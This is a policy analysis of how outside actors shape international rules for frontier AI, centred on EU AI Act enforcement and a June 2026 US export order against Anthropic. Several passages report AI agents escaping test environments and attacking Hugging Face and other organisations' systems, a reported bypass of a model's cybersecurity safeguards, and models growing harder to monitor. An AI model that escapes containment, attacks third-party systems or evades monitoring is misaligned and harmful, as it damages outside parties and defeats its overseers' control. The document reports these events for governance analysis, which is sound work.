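# Roles of external actors in setting international rules for frontier AI systems

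## Who counts as an outsider, and the three roles an outsider can take

International rules for frontier AI are the laws, agreements and voluntary commitments that govern how companies train, test and release the most capable AI systems across national borders. A frontier system is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. A frontier developer is a company that trains such systems, and its home state is the state whose law governs it at its headquarters. An external actor, or outsider, is a party outside the developer, its home state, or both. Examples include a foreign government or United Nations body, which is outside the home state, and a rival company, which is outside the developer whose system a rule governs even if both companies are in the same city.

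Outsiders have an interest in these rules because people in countries with no authority over the companies use frontier systems and suffer from their misuse. How large a part outsiders should have is disputed. Outsiders might decide the rules with the home state, help others agree on them, or supply a service such as testing without taking part in the decision.

### Who builds frontier systems, and where

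Most frontier developers work in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", so frontier development is probably more concentrated than these counts suggest. Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train the frontier models in a database of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

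The United States leads China narrowly in models and widely in hardware. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, the large groups of processors that developers use to train and run models, and China held 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that in 2026 Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as its American competitor Nvidia. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028.

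Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

For most governments, this means that the main decisions are made abroad. Company executives, working under the home state's law, decide whether to train a larger system, when to release it and which customers may have it. A ministry in Lisbon or Nairobi can regulate the people who use the system at home, but it cannot order the developer to wait. Middle powers are better placed than other outsiders. These are states or unions that host no frontier developer but have weight as a market, regulator, supplier or diplomatic actor. The Huawei estimate shows why a supplier can have weight, since a country that makes scarce memory chips can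 bargain with them. A growing number of governments are trying to stop being outsiders through "sovereign AI" strategies, which aim at domestic models and computing capacity, although Stanford HAI finds that advanced development remains concentrated in a small number of countries.

### Three roles and a test

A principal is a party that can impose a rule or whose consent the rule needs. (This differs from the economic sense of "principal", someone who delegates a task to an agent.) A mediator helps the principals reach agreement but has no power to decide for them. An auxiliary supplies the principals with a service, such as facts, testing, drafting, a venue or monitoring. Many parties have none of these three roles, and those that a rule or a system binds or harms are affected outsiders.

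Three questions, taken in order, sort the parties to a dispute. The first "yes" settles the label.

1. Can the party impose the rule, or block it by withholding consent? Then it is a principal.
2. Does it carry proposals between those who can? Then it is a mediator.
3. Does it only supply a service to those who decide? Then it is an auxiliary.

Who counts as an outsider depends on the rule, so the rule has to be named first. "Block" also has to be read strictly. Many parties can complain about a rule, delay it or make it expensive, and if they all counted as principals, the term would cover almost anyone able to bring a legal challenge.

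A hypothetical dispute shows how the sorting works. The legislature in a developer's home state is considering a bill that would give a public institute thirty days to test each new frontier system before release. A foreign regulator in a large market where the developer sells wants ninety days. A UN body offers to help. A rival developer in a third country has built the best available tests of whether a system can assist a cyberattack.

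As long as the rule is a domestic bill, the home state is the only principal, because its legislature can pass the bill over any foreign objection. The foreign regulator is an auxiliary if the legislature asks it for technical advice, and an affected outsider if it writes to the legislature unasked. The regulator may well be able to require ninety days of testing for any system sold in its own market, which would make it the principal of a second rule but give it no vote on the bill.

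Suppose the two governments decide to write a single rule, so that one round of testing will serve both markets. Either can refuse to sign, so both are principals. If UN staff carry offers between the governments and suggest a period of sixty days, the UN body is a mediator. If it only lends them a room and an interpreter, it is an auxiliary. If the two governments promised in advance to accept whatever period the UN body chose, it would be a principal, however neutral its manner, because its choice would settle the matter.

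The rival developer has no say in any of this. It is an auxiliary for as long as the institute uses its test tasks, and it has an obvious interest in how a competitor's system scores. If the institute builds its own tasks and the joint rule also covers the rival's systems, the rival becomes an affected outsider. If the governments instead gave up on legislation and asked the developers for a common testing pledge that took effect only when all of them had signed, the rival would be a principal with a veto.

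The labels describe a party's position at one stage of one dispute. The same party can hold different roles at different stages, and a label does not mean that the party ought to have the role. The test is least certain for the developer whose system is at issue. The developer is legally required to obey the home state, but on one view private firms hold the decisive power anyway, since nobody can test a system that its owner will not hand over.

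### Outsiders in constitution-making

Foreign governments and experts have often helped shape constitutions in countries emerging from conflict, which has long raised the question of how an outsider can help without taking over. *Constitution building after conflict* (2011), a policy paper from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, recommends restraint. It says that national actors should choose the process as far as is practicable, and that foreigners should wait for "invitation points" rather than look for "entry points". This leaves control over foreign involvement with the people whose constitution it is.

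The paper also separates process from content. Process covers the steps from the first initiative through negotiation and drafting to enactment and implementation, while content is what the provisions lay down. An outsider might, for example, press for public hearings but take no position on the powers of the president. One leading consultant to Afghanistan thought that foreigners there should have pushed much harder on process and less on substance. International IDEA admits that the separation is imperfect, because a choice of process can also be partly a choice of content. Relying on invitations is also difficult, because somebody must be entitled to issue them. In Zimbabwe, one side of the crisis wanted international engagement while the other resisted it, and the paper gives no general answer to how outsiders could assist in such a case.

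Tunisia, which wrote a new constitution between 2011 and 2014, is the clearest example of accepted help in practice. In *Demystifying How Constitutions Are Made*, Pastor y Camarasa uses assembly records, the outside organisations' own documents and twenty-two interviews to distinguish five ways in which foreigners supplied expertise. They testified before the assembly's committees, advised individuals one to one, took drafters on study trips and organised events, and the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, gave an opinion on the draft. Almost all of this work was auxiliary. Some of it was informal, and earlier accounts missed it because they covered only official involvement. Classifying parties by their formal titles alone risks the same omission.

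Help can also turn into control. The legal scholar Al-Ali, in *Constitutional drafting and external influence*, gives Iraq in 2005 as an example. American and UN officials objected to a draft article that made women's equality subject to Islamic law, and the Iraqi drafters replaced it. But on federalism, the United States Embassy took over the administration of the drafting process, and a minority of parties got their scheme for strong regions and a weak centre into the text. Most Iraqi political forces objected, but they were no longer taking part in the talks. UN advisers warned in an internal review that the scheme would leave the central government underpowered. When the review leaked, the UN's spokesman disowned it and called the process "Iraqi-owned and Iraqi-led". On Al-Ali's account, the embassy was by then much closer to a principal than to an adviser, whatever its official position.

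Al-Ali blames a lack of oversight. Institutions in the country writing the constitution rarely review what foreign officials do there, and neither do institutions in the officials' own country, so the officials feel free to put their own state's interests first. The host government can still refuse what they propose, as Sudan's did. American and Norwegian officials got changes favouring the South into a draft peace agreement, but the government's negotiators in Khartoum rejected the changes and cut back the role of all the foreigners involved.

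He does, however, find wide agreement that direct intervention is permissible or even necessary when a draft would grossly violate fundamental rights. Outsiders also have grounds to press their case when a draft departs from settled international practice, such as the independence of judges. One would expect them to give way when there is only a difference of opinion, though in Sudan they did not. His three main case studies are of Iraq, Afghanistan and Bosnia, which were all in or just out of war, so they show outsiders at their strongest. A government negotiating AI rules in peacetime can usually refuse with less serious consequences.

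### Three kinds of mediator

The second source of ideas is the study of diplomacy. In *International Mediation*, Zartman and Touval (1985) worked from eight cases, including Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan in 1966 and Algerian mediation over the American hostages in Iran in 1980 and 1981. They distinguish three roles a mediator can play.

A communicator carries messages between parties who cannot make contact, or cannot offer a concession directly without looking weak. A formulator proposes a solution, often by redefining the issue. In the talks over Rhodesia, for instance, British foreign secretary Lord Carrington suggested that a settlement could combine one side's demands for a constitution with the other's demand for a free and fair election. A manipulator goes further and uses its own resources to influence the parties. US secretary of state Henry Kissinger offered economic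 aid to the white Rhodesian settlers, and the Organization of American States at times told quarrelling members that they would get no development funds until they resolved their disputes.

All three kinds are mediators under the three-question test, because the parties remain free to reject what the mediator brings. Zartman and Touval distinguish mediation from arbitration on the same basis, since parties to an arbitration commit beforehand to accept the verdict. The manipulator is the hardest to classify. A state that offers money for an agreement is still mediating, but if it threatens to withhold something the other side cannot do without, such as advanced chips or entry to a very large market, that side may be formally free to refuse but unable to do so in practice. It is then more accurate to call the state a principal.

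They argue that a mediator's leverage has three sources: the parties' need for a solution, their sensitivity to the mediator favouring one side, and their interest in rewards that the mediator can give or withhold. The need for a solution matters most, and a mediator can sharpen the parties' sense of it but cannot create it where none exists. Parties accept a mediator who seems able to produce an outcome they can live with, even if that mediator is not neutral. These findings rest on a small set of cases weighted towards successes, and the two scholars concede that their theory explains the limits of leverage better than how to increase it.

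### What carries over to AI

Much of both literatures applies to AI. An outsider can press for a fair process without dictating the content of a rule, a helper's own interests need watching, and a go-between needs parties who want a settlement. However, two features of AI fit badly with both literatures.

The first difference from constitution-making is that rules for frontier AI affect more than one people and territory. The case for deferring to insiders on a constitution is that they will live under the result, while foreign advisers will go home. With a frontier system, outsiders live with the result too. If a home state sets its testing rule too low and someone abroad uses the system to attack a hospital, the patients had no vote in the legislature that set the rule. That gives a foreign government a stronger claim to a share in the decision than any constitutional adviser has. But nearly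 every state can point to some possible harm, and if all of them had to consent, one government could block a rule that all the others needed. Exposure to harm is a reason to be heard, and perhaps to have a say over rules with serious effects at home, but it does not by itself justify giving every exposed state a veto.

The second is that the disputed object belongs to a firm. When India and Pakistan agreed at Tashkent to withdraw their forces, each government commanded the forces it promised to withdraw. A home state that promises foreign inspectors access to a company's model may need a new law, or the company's goodwill, to deliver it. Zartman and Touval observe that a mediator should not risk promising more than the other side can produce. In AI disputes that is a practical difficulty from the first meeting, and a mediator who speaks only to governments may be missing the firm that owns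 the model.

The timing also differs, because mediation works best when a stalemate hurts both sides, and a dispute over a testing rule may hurt only one. The developer can keep releasing systems during negotiations, so its home state may feel little need to settle.

### Sovereignty in three senses

Arguments about outsiders usually come to involve "sovereignty", but people do not always mean the same thing by the word, so we need to distinguish three kinds of authority.

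Sovereignty traditionally means authority over territory. In the traditional view, as Al-Ali describes it, a sovereign state is the only authority able to use force within its borders and is subject only to international law. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter accordingly bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures against threats to peace. States have since given up parts of this authority, often willingly, by joining bodies such as the World Trade Organization and accepting the rulings of international courts.

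Authority over home companies is a state's power to decide what developers headquartered there may build, when they may release a system and to whom they may sell, including customers abroad. Authority over market access is the power to set the terms on which foreign companies may sell to people in the state.

When a factory sells its goods locally, one government holds all three kinds of authority. With a frontier system, different governments may hold them, since a company may train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and serve users in a hundred more. In the invented dispute, the home state exercises authority over a home company, while the foreign regulator's ninety-day demand rests on authority over market access. Each government's actions affect the other's territory, though neither has sent anyone across a border. So a complaint that a foreign rule "violates our sovereignty"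 settles little until the speaker says which authority is at stake. A state can rely on established practice when it refuses to let in an unsafe product, but to claim a right to be supplied with a foreign company's product it needs a further argument, such as a contract, a treaty or a duty not to cause sudden harm.

### How the nine cases were chosen

Each of the nine cases involves an actual or proposed rule for frontier systems and at least one outsider with a serious claim to a role in it. Most date from 2025 and 2026, since older disputes concerned much weaker systems. The cases were also chosen for variety. The European Union acts through its market, while the United States acted through its authority over home companies in a June 2026 order that cut off foreign users. The talks between Washington and Beijing involve two home states. Singapore, South Korea, India and the hosts of the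 AI summits appear as possible go-betweens, and the UN bodies and a China-led world AI organisation appear as forums of varying ambition.

Evaluators, the public institutes or independent organisations that test a developer's system and report their findings, come closest to being pure auxiliaries. Australia is included as an affected state, after the breach of its Medicare portal. Developers that set rules for one another are included because their outsiders are competitors rather than foreigners. The proposed treaties raise the question of who would decide and who would only join later.

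These hand-picked cases can show what gives a party its role and how the role works, but not how often outsiders end up in each role. Any claim that a different role would have served better is a judgement about something that did not happen. The treaties exist only as proposals, so they have no record of performance to compare such a judgement with.

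## The European Union's rules for models built abroad

The European Union hosts no frontier developer, but its AI Act of 2024 imposes binding duties on those in the United States and China. This makes it the clearest example of an outsider acting as a principal. Its power comes from its control over access to a market of twenty-seven countries. It has no comparable authority over what a developer builds in California and sells only to Americans, though its enforcement in late 2026 has raised the question of how far European rules can govern work inside foreign laboratories.

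### From a foreign laboratory to the European market

The Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. The law firm Taylor Wessing quotes the definition of a provider as any person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether paid or free. A company can be a provider wherever it is based. A developer that builds its model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in Europe has also placed the model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even a model that a company uses only for internal processes can count as placed on the market if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

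The heavier duties depend on how much computation the developer used in training. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the Union. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model's particular characteristics remove the risk, and the Commission is reviewing the threshold. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but it suits an overseas regulator because the developer knows the figure before anyone uses the model and it is the same in every country.

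Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Under RGPD's *Article 55*, a provider whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or do harm). It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use, record and report serious incidents, and secure the model against cyberattack. A developer that releases such a model under an open licence has the same duties.

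Suppose a company in San Francisco plans a model that will take 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing a model of this class. Before launching in Madrid, it appoints a representative inside the EU as the regulator's contact. When its chatbot opens to Spanish users, the model is on the market and all the duties apply. If the company never offered the model to Europeans, most of the law would not apply to it, however dangerous the model was.

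### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify what counts as an adequate evaluation or a secure model. Independent experts helped the EU fill in this detail by writing a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025 after consultations with companies and other interested parties. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and the chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk.

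Signing the Code is voluntary. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach.

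The AI Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign the Code. Under Article 55, a provider of a systemic-risk model that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and nobody has yet established one for general-purpose models. Signatories can therefore cite the Code only as evidence that they comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to all providers. As a result, the most detailed safety rules in the European system bind only the companies that chose to sign them.

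### What the Commission can do to a provider

The model duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises model providers, can now demand documents and information, and can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

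The Commission can also fine providers. The maximum, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion in the previous financial year, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can set a lower fine, and before imposing any fine it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information and refusing the Commission access to a model.

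Losing the market would cost such a company far more than a fine. If it made a quarter of its sales in the EU, the largest possible fine would equal about six weeks of European revenue, while a withdrawal would end all European revenue from that model. But carrying out the threat would also hurt European businesses, because they would lose the model too, as they had already learned from the American order of June 2026. A fine is easier to use, and the Commission has been willing to fine American companies under other laws. In July 2026 it imposed penalties totalling €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

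The Commission has the legal power to obtain information from developers but may lack the expertise to judge it. In a parliamentary answer covered by Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The EU announced 38 additional staff just before enforcement began. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the office, and the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' own results. For now, though, a few dozen safety specialists have to check the claims of companies that know their models much better. The Commission does have five years to impose a fine, and a draft described in Rijo (2026), *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, would let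 each of six kinds of investigative step restart that period, up to a total of ten years.

### The first requests for information

Security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission an early occasion to use its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public.

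In the last week of August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than thirty companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia and included Chinese companies.

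The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Replies were mandatory, though the title may have suggested otherwise because a "simple" request carries no duty to reply in other parts of the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a model provider or its representative must supply the information the Commission requests or risk a fine. Virkkunen told journalists that all the main companies had answered by November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

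On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models had caused them. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This limits any reporting duty, since a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

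By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The sources expected a decision that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No developer had yet paid a fine under the model rules, so the EU had shown that it could make foreign companies answer questions, but not that it could make them change a model.

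### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The incidents happened during tests, which gives the companies a possible defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not yet cover a model that breaks out of a test. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

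This is a broad reading, because placing a model on the market normally means offering it to somebody, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers is not being offered to anyone. The duties themselves give the Commission better support. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and a provider has to notify the Commission while the model is still in development. The office could use these provisions to treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is how Bloomberg's sources describe one possible case. But the companies could reply that even the duties covering development apply only to models they have marketed or intend to market in the EU.

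The answer affects the EU's role as much as it affects the two companies. If the Act applies only to models placed on the market, a purely internal model could damage European systems while the EU remained an affected outsider, relying on ordinary criminal and civil law and the goodwill of the home state. If the courts uphold the Commission's reading, the EU becomes a principal over some of what happens inside a Californian laboratory before any sale. Its claim to authority would then extend beyond market access to harm within its territory. That claim has a sound basis where there are European victims, but it would be much weaker if the Commission used it to supervise tests with no effect in Europe.

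### Pressure from Washington

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase the tension. In August 2025, Trump had already threatened on Truth Social to use tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. If he did this to the EU, it could lose more in trade than it gains from a safety investigation.

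The charge that the model rules discriminate against American companies is not very convincing. The rules apply to Mistral as they do to OpenAI, and the August requests went to companies on three continents. American companies carry most of the burden, but mainly because they build most of the models above the threshold. Virkkunen has also pointed out that several American states are investigating the incidents.

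Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November. The Commission then renewed its push for a global agreement, which Virkkunen said it was pursuing through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Meanwhile, a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties, including removal from the market. The group also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to verify those claims.

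### Whether the rules spread beyond Europe

If a company changes its product worldwide to satisfy a European rule, that rule ends up governing people elsewhere. Lawyers call this the Brussels Effect, and their usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides of the dispute over whether the AI Act will have a similar effect.

Christoph argues that companies can vary their compliance with AI rules by market more easily than they could with the GDPR. To satisfy the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that handled personal data, and then had no economic reason to run weaker ones in other countries. An AI developer can release the same model everywhere while preparing full risk assessments and disclosures for Europe and the minimum for other markets. The second set of paperwork costs little because the model is already built. Christoph makes an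 exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. European rules could then influence practice elsewhere if the EU specified them early enough.

Iradukunda holds that the Code of Practice already works this way. Its safety measures apply to the model, not to the separate products that companies build on it. Iradukunda expects signatories to treat the Code as their standard everywhere because making a different model for each market would be too expensive.

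The answer probably varies by duty. A file that a developer sends to the AI Office does not help a user in Brazil. But a developer has to secure every copy of a model, because a thief who copies it from a server in Texas has the same model that Europeans use. The effect of evaluation depends on how the developer responds to the results. If tests show that a model can help with cyberattacks, the developer might retrain it for everyone, put an extra filter on European accounts or postpone the European launch. Only retraining would protect people in other regions. The best evidence for Iradukunda's view would be a case in which a developer changed a model for all its users because of the Code. The Commission may find one, since it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their safety practices after the incidents.

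Supporters of the Act usually welcome this spread, but it complicates the case for the EU as a principal. Europeans elect the Parliament that passed the law, and they can accept higher costs or later releases in exchange for safety. People in Kenya and Japan have no such vote, so if the Code changes the model they use, Europe has made a choice for them, much as the home state does when it sets its own rules. They may well be better off, particularly if their own governments could not have obtained the same protection, but benefiting them is a different justification from having their consent.

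### Twenty middle powers compared

Rules can also spread when other legislatures copy them. Schwab and colleagues examined this possibility between 8 June and 30 July 2026 by reading the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer: the EU itself and nineteen countries and territories, including France, Japan, South Korea, Kenya, Peru and South Africa. Working from the original texts, they recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating or verifying models, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They noted who had to do what and with what legal force. When a full search found nothing, they recorded an absence to distinguish missing rules from unchecked ones. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

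Sixteen of the twenty governments address at least three of the four areas, but few have made the rules compulsory, and only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya cover all four areas without any binding law, and Chile and Nigeria have only proposals. Fifteen of the twenty binding instruments in the sample impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI. The definitions appear mostly in strategies and guidance, where a vague or mistaken definition has few consequences.

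Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires a model's developer to evaluate it. South Korea comes closest. Its Framework Act of 2025 and a decree of 2026 legally require AI businesses, including developers, to manage and assess risks. A company can assess a risk by describing what might go wrong and how it will respond, whereas an evaluation has to measure what the model does. Like the EU, South Korea uses a computing threshold and can designate particular models. The other jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI mostly rely on a written description, so a developer has to decide whether its model fits.

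Draft legislation shows some signs of imitating the EU. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would all require providers to assess risks, but none had passed when the researchers finished. The bills' wording is similar to the EU's, but legislators may have drawn on the OECD or the G7 instead, or reached the same idea independently.

The method also favours the EU to some extent, because the researchers based their four categories partly on the AI Act. They acknowledge this and warn against generalising, since they did not choose the jurisdictions at random. The working paper covers written rules, so it cannot show whether companies obey them or whether regulators get results from non-binding requests. Still, the choice of categories does not easily explain the gap over evaluation, because a binding duty to test a model would have appeared in the data wherever it existed, and the researchers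 found one only in the EU. As of mid-2026, other countries had borrowed terms from the AI Act and drafted a few bills based on it, but hardly any had taken on the EU's role.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, argues that middle powers would be wise not to use domestic law to constrain frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues report his view that doing so was always of marginal value and is now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and enforcement against the leading companies is politically fragile. Technology rules with effects abroad used to work when few politicians paid attention to them, but AI is now a central issue in Washington, and the US government regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Countries without a frontier developer suffer the disruption from AI and receive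 little of the gain. If they pursue sovereignty through rules they cannot enforce, Leicht expects them to end up on a "permanent periphery". He recommends that they govern how people and businesses use models at home, and make themselves hard to replace in the supply chain.

Part of this argument has not held up. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. But it left in place the main duties on general-purpose models and the power to fine, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The delays are therefore little evidence about the rules for frontier developers. The argument about political fragility is still unsettled, because the hard decisions on proceedings, fines and withdrawal have yet to be made. If the Commission dropped the investigation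 in return for a trade concession, Leicht would have been right about political fragility, the most important part of the argument.

Another objection to governing only the use of models is practical. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the developer's choice of training data and safety training, and a law aimed at users takes effect only after someone has made the images. The summer's incidents are even harder for Leicht to answer, because the agents escaped during the developers' own tests, when no customer was using them and rules on deployment would not have applied.

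Leicht's argument is stronger for smaller countries. The EU can make demands because few developers would willingly give up a market of its size. Kenya's bill might contain the same duty as the AI Act, but a developer could withhold its model from Kenya and lose little, while Kenyans would bear most of the loss. Such a country may do better by joining its neighbours in a common rule, or by relying on evaluations that the EU has already demanded. Schwab and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that governments can close many gaps in domestic law without waiting for an international agreement, although they accept that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories.

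The EU itself would probably have learned less in a lesser role, such as an auxiliary that offered developers test facilities and read whatever they chose to share. It had something like that arrangement in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it voluntarily. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office later judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and turned to formal requests.

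The EU is also poorly suited to mediate, because it would have to bring the United States to an agreement while investigating two American companies. Zartman and Touval found that mediators need not be neutral, but Washington currently has little reason to expect an acceptable outcome from the Commission. The EU can still negotiate for a global agreement, but as a party with its own law to defend.

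## The United States order that cut off foreign users in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and Commerce lifted the order eighteen days later. The United States used its authority over a domestic company, and users and governments elsewhere had no part in the decision. The European Union can keep a foreign model out of its market, but it cannot make another government allow a model to be offered abroad.

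### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had restrictions on tasks such as cybersecurity work. Anthropic removed some of those restrictions from Mythos 5 and gave it to a much smaller group.

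Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats them across a wide range of tasks. A person close to the company said in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government had approved the release.

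An Amazon researcher then reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The dispute is difficult to judge from outside because, according to Anthropic, officials gave it their evidence only verbally.

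Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main terms. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to supply either model to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person", wherever located. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. It mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern might obtain the models, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics.

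The order left Americans free to use both models, but to keep serving them, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user, including those who reached the models through another company's software. For example, a bank in Ohio might have built Fable 5 into an internal tool that a Canadian contractor also used. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The company's less capable models stayed available. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations testing an earlier preview of Mythos also kept their access.

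The order came during a feud between the Trump administration and Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its contract with the Pentagon. Some observers therefore saw the order as punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by calling Mythos too dangerous for general release. A government that wants to know whether its own access is safe has reason to care which motive was behind the order, even though either would have had the same effect on foreign users.

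### Exports, deemed exports and cloud access

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

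The law also covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a French engineer working in an Ohio factory receives a controlled blueprint, the law treats this as an export to France. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The letter explicitly covered deemed exports, so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in San Francisco.

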